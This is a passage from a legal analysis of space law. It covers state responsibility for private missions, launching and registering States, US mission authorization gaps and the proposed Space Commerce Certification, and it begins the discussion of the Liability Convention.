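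On Schmeichel's and Bartz's reading, the test was not an activity of the nation, so the government has not breached Article IV. The government had to authorize and supervise the company, and it can produce the licence and inspection records to show that it did. The complaint fails unless there is evidence that officials ordered the test or that the government later adopted it as its own.

Capurso's reading also clears the government of breaching Article IV. The other state would instead have to argue that the government failed to assure conformity under Article VI. In its defence, the government would need to show that its inspections were adequate for a mission that could carry a weapon, not just that officials had followed their usual procedure. The government would also breach its duties if, after the discovery, it let the company fly again without investigating or punishing it.

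Nelson argues that the readings lead to much the same results in practice. Nelson's example is also a weapons test on the Moon, which the government either authorizes or fails to detect. Nelson gives three reasons why the government may well be responsible under either reading. First, a state is not allowed to authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do. Second, a state that misses a violation can be accused of failing to supervise. Third, authorizing or supervising a company could be enough to attribute the company's conduct to the state.

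The last reason is doubtful, since an ordinary licence does not make a company's conduct the state's own under the general rules. The others are good reasons to hold a government responsible if it approved the test or was careless. They do not apply if it inspected the lander properly and was deceived, unless any failure to detect a violation counts as a failure to supervise. Cheng's reading gives a different answer from the other two when a government is deceived in this way.

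In 2019 an American foundation apparently hid tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions, on an Israeli lander that the American and Israeli governments had cleared for its mission to the Moon. Capurso argues that Israel was not responsible under Article VI because it could not reasonably have discovered the animals. Under Cheng's reading, Israel's good faith would be no defence if carrying them to the Moon broke a rule of the treaty.

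### Companies and the making of customary law

Attribution may also give companies a part in making the law. Customary law develops from the practice of states, and a company's behaviour does not ordinarily count as state practice. The legal scholar M. J. Durkee argues that if a private space mission counts as the state's own act for purposes of responsibility, it can also count as state practice when lawyers interpret the treaty or look for a customary rule. Durkee calls this "attributed lawmaking".

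The process depends on governments staying silent. In the passage Nelson quotes, Durkee says that when a company publicly asserts a legal rule and acts on it, and its government does nothing, the government has "implicitly" accepted the rule. For instance, a mining company might announce that it may exclude others from a wide zone around its equipment on the Moon, and then do so. If its government did not object, a later claimant could cite the episode as that state's practice.

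McDonald regards this as a democratic deficit. Governments are supposed to represent their citizens when they make international law, whereas companies represent their owners and are not bound by the treaty. A few states license most of the large companies, so this could also give those states more influence over rules that apply to everyone. Stotler suggests that Starlink may already have influenced what counts as acceptable risk in orbit. China complained to the United Nations in December 2021 that Starlink satellites had come dangerously close to its space station.

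An act attributed to a state for one purpose does not automatically count as its act for every other purpose. Article VI covers responsibility and does not mention lawmaking. A single government's silence would not create a customary rule either, since custom requires general practice and acceptance by other states. If Schmeichel or Capurso is right, a purely private mission is not state practice, but companies would still have some influence. McDonald notes that national space laws are state practice on any view, and governments often write those laws in response to what their companies want to do.

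## Which state answers for a mission that involves several

The dispute over attribution matters only once other governments know which state to hold to account, and a commercial mission can have ties to several. A company may be incorporated in one country, buy its launch in a second and control its satellite from a third.

The Outer Space Treaty connects states to missions in three ways, and each depends on different facts. Responsibility under Article VI, and the duty of the "appropriate State" to supervise, depend on who is conducting the activity now. Liability under Article VII depends on who took part in the launch, which may have happened years ago. Jurisdiction and control under Article VIII stay with the State of registry, the state that has the object on its register.

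When a government launches its own satellite from its own territory and controls it from there, all three connections lead to that government. With private operators, foreign launch sites and sales in orbit, they can now lead to different states.

### The four kinds of launching State

A state is a launching State if it launches an object or procures the launch, or if the launch takes place from its territory or facility. One launch can have several launching States, and each is liable for damage the object causes.

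Capurso gives each of the four criteria for a launching State its own role. "Territory" includes territorial waters and airspace and, on Capurso's reading, the state's registered ships and aircraft. China is therefore the launching State for a rocket launched from a Chinese vessel in the Yellow Sea. "Facility" matters when the launch site is in another state's territory or outside any state's territory. Russia runs the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan, and in 1967 Italy launched a satellite from a platform off the coast of Kenya. A state "launches" when it sends up its own rocket from another country's site, as Italy does with its Vega rocket in French Guiana. It "procures" a launch when it buys the whole service abroad.

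Whether a state counts as a launching State depends entirely on what happened at the launch, so a state cannot lose or acquire that status later.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "procures". Article VII refers to a "State Party" that procures a launch, but today the customer is often a company. Many scholars treat a company's purchase as its state's purchase. They argue that the home state is the one able to control the company, and that victims gain another government to claim against. Capurso replies that this amends the treaty instead of interpreting it, and that in practice victims can always claim from the state that provided the territory or facility. The wording supports Capurso, but if Cheng is right that a company's space activities count as its state's own, the company's purchase of a launch may count too.

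Governments have not settled whether a State becomes a launching State when a private company based there buys a launch. In the early 2000s Britain did not regard itself as a launching State for satellites whose launches had been bought by Inmarsat, a privatized operator based in Britain. It had apparently taken the opposite view a few years earlier. The United Nations' *Registration Data on Space Objects Launched by the United Kingdom* includes APSTAR-I, which was launched from China in 1994. The satellite's connection to Britain was its owner, a company in Hong Kong, then a British territory.

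### What registration adds

The Registration Convention of 1975 requires a launching State to enter each space object in a national register and report it to the United Nations. Only a launching State can be the State of registry. If there are several launching States, they must agree on which of them will register the object. They may also make separate agreements about jurisdiction, according to the convention's text as reprinted by NTI, an American security non-profit.

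Under Article VIII, the state that registers an object "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it, and other states that find the object must return it. Capurso stresses the word "retain". A state can keep only what it already has, so on this view registration is evidence of jurisdiction and does not create it. Bernhard Schmidt-Tedd, a German space lawyer, holds that a state gains jurisdiction by registering. Suppose the launch country registers a satellite that a foreign company operates from abroad. Schmidt-Tedd would say that the launch country has legal authority over the satellite, even if it cannot exercise that authority in practice. Capurso would say that registering the satellite gives the launch country no rights under Article VIII.

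For most spacecraft the practical difference is small. Von der Dunk observed in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* (2025) that registration helps governments mainly with crewed missions. If nobody is on board, a government achieves more by using its ordinary power over the people in the control room.

The records are also incomplete. The UN's space office, UNOOSA (2023), counted almost 17,000 satellites launched since the space age began, of which states had registered 15,550.

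### Tests for the appropriate State

The treaty defines launching States but not the appropriate State. Under the simplest test, which is territorial, a government must authorize and supervise whatever people do in space from its soil, where it can send inspectors and seize equipment. But a mission may use the territory of several countries, and the test does not cover a company that works from a ship on the high seas unless the flag state intervenes.

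Under a nationality test, the appropriate state is the operator's home state. The United States, for example, requires its citizens to get a licence before launching a rocket abroad. Nationality is easy to look up, and the test stops companies from escaping supervision by moving their staff. The test's weakness is enforcement, because a government cannot send officials into a control room in another country without that country's consent.

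Registration would publicly record which State answers for a mission, but many satellites are not on any register. The launching States choose among themselves which one registers a satellite, so the entry may name a State with no power over the operator.

Some writers would choose the appropriate State from among the launching States, so that the government that supervises a mission also pays for its accidents. Capurso objects that a launching State always remains one, while control of a satellite can pass to a country that took no part in the launch.

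Capurso proposes a test of control, under which the appropriate State is the one whose territory contains the mission control centre. Antennas and data centres elsewhere do not count, since only the control centre can order the satellite to change course or shut down. In Capurso's hypothetical example, the Italian company D-Orbit launches a carrier full of small satellites, and Italy's secret services then discover a bomb in one of them. Italy orders the company not to release that satellite. If the company refuses, Italian officials can take over the control centre, but only if the centre is in Italy.

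Several national laws fit this test. Belgium regulates whoever has "effective control" of a space object, and Japan requires a licence to control a spacecraft from a facility in Japan.

The example shows who can stop a satellite in an emergency, but much of a state's duty arises earlier, when the design has to be checked and the mission approved or refused. The company's home state may be better placed to do that. Capurso also understates what a home state can do about a company's operations abroad. The home state can withdraw a licence, fine the company or prosecute its directors, and Capurso accepts that penalties may be enough to change a foreign subsidiary's conduct. A control centre is also fairly easy to move, so a company looking for a lenient government could relocate it.

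### Two appropriate States at once

Capurso argues that there can be only one appropriate State, because Article VI uses the singular. This is a weak argument, because the Registration Convention also uses the singular. It requires "the launching State" to register an object, and its next paragraph sets out what to do when there are two or more launching States.

State practice suggests that more than one state can be responsible for the same mission. According to von der Dunk, the general assumption now is that a state's "national activities" include those conducted from its territory and those conducted by its nationals, wherever they are. They arguably also include activities involving ships, aircraft or space objects that the state has registered. A company from one country that operates a satellite from another country would then need to satisfy both governments.

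Capurso's own survey supports this. Of the almost thirty states with licensing laws, about twenty regulate the operation or control of space objects, but 25 have some rule based on nationality. Capurso thinks these nationality rules rest on a misreading of Article VI and that governments should repeal them. The practice of 25 governments is hard to dismiss as a misreading, although their rules differ a good deal. Belgium's rule applies only where an international agreement provides for it, and Norway's applies only in places outside every state's sovereignty.

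The better view is that two states can both be appropriate for the same mission and may divide the supervision between them. British law already allows the government to waive its own licence requirement if an arrangement with another country secures compliance with Britain's obligations. Without such an arrangement, each government may assume that the other is supervising. Cheng warned that a state cannot avoid responsibility simply by alleging that another state is more appropriate.

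### One satellite and five countries

Suppose a company incorporated in state A, with a parent company in state B, buys a satellite launch from a firm in state C. The firm launches from C's territory, and the company controls the satellite from state D. Two years later, it sells the satellite in orbit to a company in state E, which moves the controls there. The table applies the prevailing view that both territory and nationality count in deciding which states answer for an activity.

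| State | Must it authorize? | Is it responsible under Article VI? | Is it liable under Article VII? | Can it act after the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (incorporation) | Yes, until the sale | Yes, until the sale | Disputed; permanently, if the company's purchase of the launch counts as A's | Only against the seller |
| B (parent company) | No | No | No | No |
| C (launch) | Yes, for the launch | Yes, for the launch | Yes, permanently | No |
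| D (control) | Yes, until the controls move | Yes, until the controls move | No | No |
| E (buyer) | Yes, from the sale | Yes, from the sale | No | Yes |

A and D remain responsible for breaches that took place before the sale. Under Capurso's test, A would not appear in the authorization or responsibility columns, and D would supervise the satellite before the sale and E afterwards.

While the parent company's subsidiary owns the satellite, B has some influence through the parent, but that influence is unreliable. In the 1960s the US Treasury ordered an American company to stop its French subsidiary from supplying equipment for trucks bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, the court appointed an administrator to carry out the contract, and the Treasury withdrew its order.

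The main difficulty is deciding whether C or E answers if the satellite damages another one after the sale. Only E can order the satellite to move once it has been sold, but Article VII does not make E liable. C may face a claim as a launching State, although it has had no say over the satellite since lift-off. E might owe reparation if the collision involved a breach of the treaty, but the victim's government would have to prove the breach.

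Registration does not solve this problem. C must register the satellite unless A also counts as a launching State and the two agree that A will register it. E cannot become the State of registry under the convention, however long its company operates the satellite.

### Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Azerbaijan

Transferring a satellite from one state to another is simplest when the receiving state was already a launching State. When Britain returned Hong Kong to China on 1 July 1997, four communications satellites were on the British register. All four had been launched from Xichang in China, so China qualified as a launching State throughout. Britain reported in the United Nations' *Information Furnished in Conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (1998) that it had ceased to be their State of registry on that date. In a note that the United Nations (1998) issued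 under the same title, China reported that the satellites were now on Hong Kong's own register and that China was their State of registry.

Even so, both notes are dated 27 March 1998, almost nine months after the change, and neither mentions liability. If Britain was a launching State, it remained one after taking the satellites off its register.

The case of the Dutch satellites NSS-6 and NSS-7 was harder to resolve. The American company Lockheed Martin built them for the Dutch company New Skies Satellites. The French company Arianespace launched them from French Guiana in 2002, and New Skies took them over in orbit. The UN's online index marked them as "for Netherlands".

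The Dutch government objected in a letter that the United Nations published as *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003* (2003). It denied being a launching State or the State of registry, because people outside its jurisdiction had launched the satellites and put them in position. But it accepted responsibility for their operation under Article VI and said it had jurisdiction and control over them under Article VIII. In effect, the Netherlands agreed to supervise the satellites but did not accept a launching State's duty to pay for any damage they caused.

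*Lost in Space*, a post on the blog of the European Journal of International Law, disputes the Dutch position. It argues that New Skies ordered the satellites and accepted delivery, so on a broad reading the company procured the launches, and the Netherlands should have registered the satellites. The post also cites the Netherlands' acceptance of responsibility under Article VI as support, but a state can be responsible for how a company operates a satellite without having procured its launch.

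The Netherlands later created a register with two parts, one for objects of which it is the State of registry and a "national part" for objects that it supervises without being a launching State. A Dutch list in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (2010) places seven satellites in the national part. Six belonged to New Skies. The seventh, Delfi-C, belonged to Delft University of Technology and was launched from India in 2008. The list gives no date for a transfer of Delfi-C, so the Netherlands could not rely on delivery in orbit as it had in 2003. It apparently also holds that a launch bought by a Dutch university does not make the Netherlands a launching State.

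NSS-7 went into a disposal orbit on 25 January 2024, after more than twenty years in orbit without a State of registry. That May, the United Nations (2024) published a further Dutch note that still listed the satellite as unregistered with the UN.

Capurso's main example of a transfer is Spot-7, an imaging satellite that India launched for the French branch of Airbus in June 2014. That December, Airbus handed the satellite to Azercosmos, Azerbaijan's space agency, and built a control centre in Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan reported the satellite to the UN in 2015, and in 2017 France told the UN that it had removed the satellite from its register. Capurso treats this as proof that the role of appropriate State can pass from one country to another. The proof is imperfect because the buyer was a government agency, and a state is responsible for its own agencies under any test.

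A 2007 General Assembly resolution on registration practice provides better support. It recommends that after a "change in supervision" in orbit, the State of registry and the appropriate State cooperate to give the UN updated information. This implies that supervision can pass from one country to another, and that the State of registry and the appropriate State may be different countries.

### The software developer's state

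A satellite's software may come from yet another country. In the McGill University commentary, Wedenig argues that writing software specifically for spacecraft is a national activity in outer space, which would make the developer's home state responsible for it. Wedenig adds that only that state can effectively authorize and supervise the developers.

If this is right, a fifth state could be responsible for the satellite in the example. There could be more than five, since one engineering team may be spread over several countries, as Wedenig notes. The software alone would not make the developer's state liable under Article VII, because writing code is not one of the four ways a state becomes a launching State.

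The point about supervision is persuasive but limited. If a fault in an automatic steering system endangers other satellites, the developers' own government is best placed to investigate how they tested it. But treating work on Earth as a space activity because it is directed at space is too broad. Companies also design engines, batteries and sensors specifically for space, and the same reasoning would make every supplier's home state responsible for part of the mission. Wedenig's commentary does not explain where this responsibility would end. Capurso's control test would exclude the developer's state unless the developer also operates the satellite.

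Wedenig finds no meaningful national law on AI software for space. Governments that follow his argument would have to license work they do not currently treat as a space activity.

### Agreements, conditions and indemnities

Governments try to address these mismatches mainly before a sale. Azerbaijan and Finland require an operator to notify them of a transfer. Denmark, France, Japan and Luxembourg require approval, so they can block a sale to a country whose supervision they do not trust. France also requires a French company to obtain authorization before it takes control of a satellite that has flown without a French licence, so that incoming satellites are supervised too.

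Approving a sale does not transfer liability, so Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg also require an agreement under which the buyer's state takes over the duty to pay for damage. This can settle which state ultimately bears the cost, but it does not bind a victim's government, which may still claim from any launching State. That state must then recover the money from its partner. Capurso adds that such agreements take longer to negotiate than a commercial sale allows, and that each resale requires another agreement involving more governments.

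An indemnity from the buying company is quicker to arrange but less secure, because the company may go bankrupt or its insurance may not cover the full amount. The buyer's government could provide the indemnity instead, but if it makes that promise to a private seller, the seller's state may not be able to enforce it under international law.

Some scholars would treat the buyer's state as a new launching State. Capurso calls this legally unfounded and argues that it is also unnecessary. Article VII does not limit liability to launching States, so general international law could make the state that controls the satellite liable as well. A launching State that had paid could then recover the money from the controlling state on the ground of unjust enrichment. The controlling state would then bear the cost, but general international law is a weak basis for this because a careful state may owe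 nothing under it even if damage occurs, as the example of the polluting factory showed. No government has yet brought a claim that would test Capurso's theory.

*Lost in Space* proposes a more modest remedy for missing registrations. The state that provided the launch would have to register the satellite unless another launching State agreed to do so. To avoid registering the satellites itself, France would have made Arianespace's launch contracts require that another state do it. Lockheed Martin would have passed that condition on to New Skies, which would have needed an assurance from the Dutch government before signing. The post recommends a General Assembly resolution because an amendment to the Registration Convention would bind only the states that accepted it. A resolution would not bind France either. If France had followed it, NSS-6 and NSS-7 would have had a State of registry,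 though that state might not have been able to command them.

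## National licensing and the activities no licence covers

The treaty binds states, so a government that wants companies to follow it needs a domestic law. Such a law usually forbids certain space activities without a licence, names the agency that issues licences and sets penalties for operating without one. Article VI leaves the details to each government. Most national laws cover launches and communications satellites adequately, but they differ much more in how they treat newer missions, such as refuelling a satellite or running a private space station.

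In resolution 68/74 of 2013, the UN General Assembly recommended what these laws should contain. The recommendations are not binding, but they make a useful checklist:

- *Scope.* The law should cover launch, re-entry, launch sites and the control of objects in orbit, and may cover more.
- *Jurisdiction.* It should apply on the state's territory and to its citizens and companies elsewhere, without duplicating another state's requirements.
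- *Procedure.* A national authority should grant, change, suspend and revoke licences under clear rules.
- *Conditions.* Licences should protect people, property and the environment, limit debris, and respect the state's security interests and international obligations.
- *Supervision.* The authority should inspect operators or require reports from them, and should be able to punish breaches.
- *Registration.* Operators should supply the information for a national register of space objects.
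- *Compensation.* The state should be able to recover from the operator what it pays for damage, and may require insurance.
- *Transfers.* Supervision should continue when a satellite changes hands in orbit.

American law is weakest in the range of private space activities it covers. Congress has never passed a general licensing law for them. Instead, it has given separate agencies power over launches, radio use and imaging of the Earth from space.

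### One satellite and three regulators

An American company that wants to sell pictures of farmland from orbit has to deal with all three of these agencies.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries. The rocket company applies for the launch licence, and the FAA reviews the satellite as part of that application. In *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, the space lawyer Montgomery (2018) explains that this payload review is limited and that the FAA does not license satellites or what they do in space. If a payload needs no other licence, the FAA may still stop the launch to protect certain American interests, including foreign policy.

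The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the satellite's radio. It also asks how the operator will limit debris and dispose of the satellite, so a communications regulator sets many of the debris rules for private spacecraft.

The Department of Commerce licenses remote sensing, meaning taking images of the Earth from space. In 2019 it proposed to extend this power to imaging from orbit around any celestial body, including the Moon. Commenters objected that the statute did not go that far, and the final rule of 2020 covered only images of the Earth taken from Earth orbit. Dunstan (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, cites this as a warning about agencies stretching their powers. TechFreedom is an American think tank that favours light regulation, and Dunstan is its senior counsel.

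The three agencies ask for overlapping information and work to different timetables. This is a nuisance for the farmland company, but together the agencies examine everything important about the mission.

### Swarm's unlicensed satellites

An American satellite that flies on a foreign rocket can miss the FAA's payload review, which the agency carries out for launches it licenses. The FCC may then be the only check. In January 2018, Swarm Technologies' satellites flew from India even though the FCC had refused permission a month earlier because they would be hard to track.

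The four satellites, built to relay small amounts of data, were each 10 centimetres square and less than 3 centimetres thick. The FCC investigated and found that Swarm had also tested radio equipment without permission, including on weather balloons. Besides the fine and the compliance plan, the December 2018 settlement put Swarm under closer FCC oversight and required it to give notice before later launches.

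The penalty was substantial for a start-up, but it came after the satellites were in orbit and could not be retrieved. The FCC could impose it only because the satellites had radios. If Swarm had launched four objects of the same size but without radios on the same rocket, they would have been no easier to track, and none of the three American licences would have applied. India could have prevented the launch by asking to see the FCC's permission first.

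### Supervision after the licence

Regulators sometimes act years after a launch. In 2012 the television company Dish promised the FCC that it would retire its EchoStar-7 satellite to an orbit 300 kilometres above its working one. The satellite ran short of fuel and got only about 122 kilometres higher. In October 2023 Dish agreed to pay $150,000, the FCC's first penalty over space debris. Nobody could move the satellite by then, so the penalty served mainly as a warning to other operators.

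The FAA has fewer powers. In 2016 it approved a lunar lander proposed by the American company Moon Express and announced that this satisfied Article VI. For continuing supervision, according to Montgomery, the FAA relied on its ability to enforce what Moon Express had stated in its application. This is a weak basis for supervision, because the FAA's main power is to stop a launch, which is no help once the lander is on the Moon. Moon Express never flew the lander, so the arrangement was never tested.

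Even before launch, officials largely depend on what applicants tell them, as the undisclosed tardigrades on the Israeli lander showed. No inspector can visit a spacecraft in orbit, so supervision after launch consists mostly of operators' reports, tracking data and the threat of penalties. Resolution 68/74 accepts reporting as an alternative to inspection. If Article VI requires only due diligence, reports may be enough for an ordinary communications satellite. Relying on them is harder to defend for a spacecraft that can take hold of other satellites.

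### Missions that fit no licence

Like the farmland satellite, a satellite that refuels others would need licences for the rocket, the radio, and any camera that photographs the Earth. None of these licences covers the riskiest part of the mission, which is approaching and attaching to another satellite. This is called the mission authorization gap. Mission authorization is government approval of what a spacecraft will do in space, as distinct from approval of its launch or radio frequencies.

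The Office of Space Commerce, the Commerce Department office that promotes the industry, lists the activities affected in *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026). They include satellite servicing, private space stations, manufacturing and computing in orbit, and work on the Moon. Other such activities are coming. Wall (2026), in *Reflect Orbital just got permission to launch its 1st space mirror*, reports that Reflect Orbital may follow its first mirror with tens of thousands more over the next ten years. Launch and radio rules have little to do with the light these mirrors would cast at night, which is the obvious concern about them.

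The FAA has tried to cover the gap through payload reviews, but the results have been inconsistent. Montgomery traced them partly through a freedom of information request. In 1999 the company INTRASPACE proposed a nuclear-powered space tug. The FAA could find no agency that would supervise the tug in orbit, and according to a draft letter from that October, the company would get no launch licence without a favourable review. In 2004 the FAA approved a model space habitat from Bigelow Aerospace without raising the issue. Ten years later, when Bigelow proposed a habitat on the Moon, the FAA encouraged the company to keep investing but withheld a favourable finding. It then approved Moon Express but warned that future missions might require new powers from Congress.

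A company could not have predicted these outcomes from the statute, and neither could its investors.

### Britain and New Zealand

The refuelling company would not face this gap in Britain. The Outer Space Act 1986 applies to launching a space object, procuring a launch, operating a space object and "any activity in outer space". The last category makes satellite servicing subject to a licence, whether or not Parliament foresaw it. The Space Industry Act 2018 now governs activities carried out from Britain, while the 1986 Act still applies to British companies operating abroad. The Civil Aviation Authority issues licences under both.

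Britain's single space licence has the advantage that one regulator considers the whole mission, though operators still need separate permission for their radio frequencies. Under the 1986 Act, the government may grant a licence only if it is satisfied that the activity will not endanger people or property, will not impair national security and is consistent with Britain's international obligations. It can inspect the operator's facilities and require the operator to get approval before a planned change of orbit. If an operator breaks the rules, the government can order it to stop or to dispose of the satellite.

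New Zealand regulates space activities mainly through payload permits. Under a 2017 law, anything launched into space from the country needs a permit whatever its purpose, so no payload escapes control because it fits no category. The minister may refuse a permit in the national interest. But many payloads belong to foreign customers, so another government is often better placed to supervise them after launch.

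A broad law settles which agency must decide about a new kind of mission, though it does not give that agency the expertise to decide well. British officials also have to work out what makes refuelling safe, but they can refuse a licence in the meantime.

### Attempts to close the gap since 2015

American governments of both parties have accepted that the problem needs solving but have disagreed over which department should be in charge and how much regulation is necessary. The news site SpacePolicyOnline recounts the failures in *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026).

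In 2015 Congress asked the Obama administration for a plan. The administration chose the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA. Republicans in Congress preferred the Department of Commerce, and a bill to that effect almost passed in 2018 but failed for unrelated reasons. The first Trump administration gave Commerce a role in managing space traffic, but plans for wider authority failed. In 2023 the Biden administration sent Congress its own proposal just before a House committee was due to consider a very different bill, and both stalled.

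On 13 August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14335, which directed the Department of Commerce to propose a way to authorize missions that Article VI covers but existing rules do not clearly govern. The administration decided not to wait for Congress.

### The Space Commerce Certification

Commerce published a first draft in December 2025 and a detailed proposal in March 2026. A company with a novel mission could choose to apply for a Space Commerce Certification, which would work as follows:

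1. The company submits one application, free of charge. It describes the spacecraft, what it will do and when operations will end, and attests that it is not a weapon and carries no weapons of mass destruction.
2. The Office of Space Commerce sends the application to other agencies, including the FAA, the FCC, NASA and the Departments of State and War. They have 30 days to review it and may ask for up to two extensions of 30 days each.
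3. An agency that objects must explain in writing why the risk is specific and compelling, why its proposed condition or refusal would work, and why nothing less restrictive would do.
4. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagree. If the Secretary and the head of another department cannot settle a dispute, it goes to the President.
5. The Secretary must approve the mission unless the company is unlikely to keep its commitments, or the mission threatens national security, American foreign relations or international obligations, or safety. A threat justifies refusal only if conditions cannot reduce it enough.
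6. After approval, the company reports significant changes. The office supervises mainly through periodic attestations and limited reporting, looks more closely if there are signs of trouble, and can revoke the certificate.

The office calls this a "presumption of approval". The government must justify a refusal, but a company does not receive approval automatically when the deadline passes. In 2017, Dunstan had proposed that a mission count as authorized after 120 days unless the government issued an order refusing it.

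The certificate's legal force would depend on the other regulators. Under the December draft, which the office published in *OSC Seeks Stakeholder Feedback on Draft “Mission Authorization” Concept*, the FCC would have accepted the certificate for everything except radio frequencies. The March version leaves that decision to the FCC, which "could" waive its debris rules on condition that a company obtains and obeys a certificate. Breaking the certificate's terms would then also break the FCC licence. The FAA could likewise accept the certificate in place of parts of its payload review.

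The office's director, Taylor Jordan, defended the plan before a House subcommittee on 15 July 2026, and eight days later Commerce announced that it would go ahead. In August the Office of Space Commerce's *Call For Interest* (2026) invited companies to volunteer for a pilot by 5 October. A certificate from the pilot has "no direct legal effect" on its own, may include recommended best practices, and does not excuse a company from any FAA or FCC requirement.

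In November the office selected four companies and published a first version of the application form for comment, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page. The office is now evaluating the companies' missions.

Industry has practical worries about the scheme. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked whether applicants would have to consider the safety of future missions as well as objects already in orbit. It also asked agencies to coordinate enforcement so that one violation would not lead to a series of penalties. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that the scheme may add to the uncertainty it is supposed to reduce. It adds a step during the pilot, because participants must still complete all the existing ones.

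### Montgomery on whether Article VI binds companies

Montgomery argues from US constitutional law that American companies need no permission for space activities that Congress has not regulated. Treaties are part of the supreme law of the land, but a treaty provision is enforceable as domestic law only if it is "self-executing", meaning that it needs no further legislation.

The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829). A treaty provided that certain Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed", and the Court read this as a promise of future action, which Congress had to carry out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court applied the same principle to the President. The United Nations Charter obliges the United States to comply with judgments of the International Court of Justice in cases to which it is a party. The Supreme Court held that the President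 still could not order state courts to follow such a judgment, because Congress had not implemented the obligation.

Article VI provides that private activities "shall require" authorization. Montgomery reads these words, too, as calling for future action, because Congress must decide which activities to supervise, how closely and through which agency. On this reading, if a president cannot enforce a treaty provision of this kind, the FAA cannot either, so it may not block a launch merely because nobody regulates what the payload will do.

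The FAA argues that it is enforcing a statute. Congress allowed it to prevent launches that would jeopardize foreign policy interests, and a breach of a major treaty might well do that. This reasonably justifies stopping a mission that would seriously offend other governments. It is a less convincing reason to stop every mission that no agency regulates, because the power to review launches would then become a general power to license activity in space, which Congress has repeatedly failed to enact.

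Montgomery expressly takes no position on what the United States owes other countries. A company could therefore fly without authorization and break no American law, while the United States breached Article VI by letting it fly. A government cannot excuse a treaty breach by pointing to gaps in its own legislation, so if Montgomery is right about domestic law, Congress has more reason to act.

Montgomery also suggests that Article VI does not require oversight of every private activity, and cites Dunstan's argument that the drafters had in mind only hazardous activities, which might expose a state to liability. But the 1963 Declaration dealt with liability in a separate paragraph, as the treaty does in Article VII, and the sentence on authorization has no exception for harmless missions.

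### TechFreedom on whether Commerce has the power

Dunstan likes the idea of a single application with firm deadlines, but argues that Commerce has no legal authority to create the scheme. Congress has told the Office of Space Commerce to foster the industry's growth, coordinate policy, represent the department in negotiations and support other agencies, but not to make rules for missions in space. The executive order cannot supply that power. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not order the Secretary of Commerce to take over steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Dunstan adds that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

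The office replies that its duty to foster the industry and its director's task of seeking the removal of obstacles to space commerce give it enough authority for a voluntary scheme. This is probably right for the pilot. Unlike seizing a steel mill, reviewing companies' plans at their request requires little authority, and the result has no legal effect.

Dunstan's objection becomes stronger if the FCC penalizes companies for breaking their certificates, because the certificates then work as regulation. The FCC would be using its own powers, but Dunstan doubts that those extend to activities such as satellite servicing, which have little to do with communications.

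A weak legal basis could also cause trouble abroad. In Dunstan's first example, Commerce certifies a servicing mission, the spacecraft hits its target, and the debris damages a foreign satellite. The foreign government argues that the United States was negligent because it licensed the mission under an unlawful scheme. This claim seems hard to win, since a defect in an agency's powers does not show that anyone was careless about the collision. Dunstan's second, more practical example is the European Union's draft Space Act, under which American companies could avoid direct European regulation if the European Commission judged American rules equivalent. The Commission might hesitate to rely on rules that an American court could strike down.

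Dunstan was commenting on the December draft, and the March proposal addresses some of the other criticisms. It requires agencies to give specific written reasons for objecting, and it closes the list of grounds for refusal. But Dunstan wanted refused companies to be able to appeal to a court under a clear standard. Under the March proposal, they can only ask the Secretary of Commerce, who made the original decision, to reconsider.

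### Whether a voluntary certificate satisfies Article VI

In testimony that the office published as *Director Jordan Testifies on OSC's "Space Commerce Certification"* (2026), Jordan told the House subcommittee that the scheme would ensure "continued compliance" with Article VI at little cost to industry. The word "continued" implies that the United States already complies, which is the best defence of a voluntary certificate. Almost every spacecraft needs a radio licence, and most American ones also go through a payload review, so a company that ignores the certificate still needs official permission. The treaty does not require that permission to come in a single document.

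The defence works for most launches from the United States, but the government's own proposal undermines it. The office wrote that existing rules leave it unclear whether or how the government could authorize and supervise every aspect of a novel mission. A company that does not want a certificate would still go through those existing processes, and Commerce "may work with the interagency to maintain insight" into what it does. That insight would not amount to supervision unless an agency could act on it. Companies with risky or unpopular plans also have the least reason to apply for a certificate.

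For a company that does apply, the certificate could become a genuine authorization if the FAA and FCC attach consequences to it. Supervision may still be too light for some missions. In the earlier example of a weapon hidden on a lunar lander, the company would simply have signed a false attestation.

Dunstan takes a more permissive view of the treaty. In 2017 testimony, which the TechFreedom comments repeat, Dunstan and a colleague argued that each country may choose how much supervision to provide, and that providing none does not in itself violate the treaty. Governments have wide discretion over the amount, but "continuing supervision" requires at least some.

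The office argues that the scheme should start as a voluntary one because it cannot write sensible rules for activities that nobody has tried, and companies should not have to wait years while it tries to. It expects to learn from real applications and to borrow standards that the satellite-servicing industry has developed. Jordan adds that investors want a predictable answer, and that burdensome rules would drive companies to register abroad.

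These are good reasons for flexible conditions and quick decisions, but they do not show that permission has to be optional. Britain requires a licence even for activities it has not yet written detailed rules about. Congress could do the same and keep the single application, the deadlines and the presumption of approval. At the July hearing, the science committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, had not decided whether legislation was necessary. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said Congress still needed to find a solution.

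## Payment for damage under the Liability Convention

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes each launching State liable for damage caused by a space object, but it contains no procedure for claiming compensation. Governments agreed on a procedure in the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention.

### What a launching State must pay for

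The Convention defines damage as death, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. A space object includes its parts and the rocket that carried it, so a falling fuel tank counts. The definition of damage does not mention the creation of debris in orbit, so a government that destroys its own satellite owes nothing under the Convention for the fragments until one of them causes such damage.

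The standard of liability depends on where the damage happens. A launching State is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if it took every precaution. It can reduce or escape payment only by proving that the claimant, or someone the claimant represents, caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. It loses that defence if its own activity broke international law.

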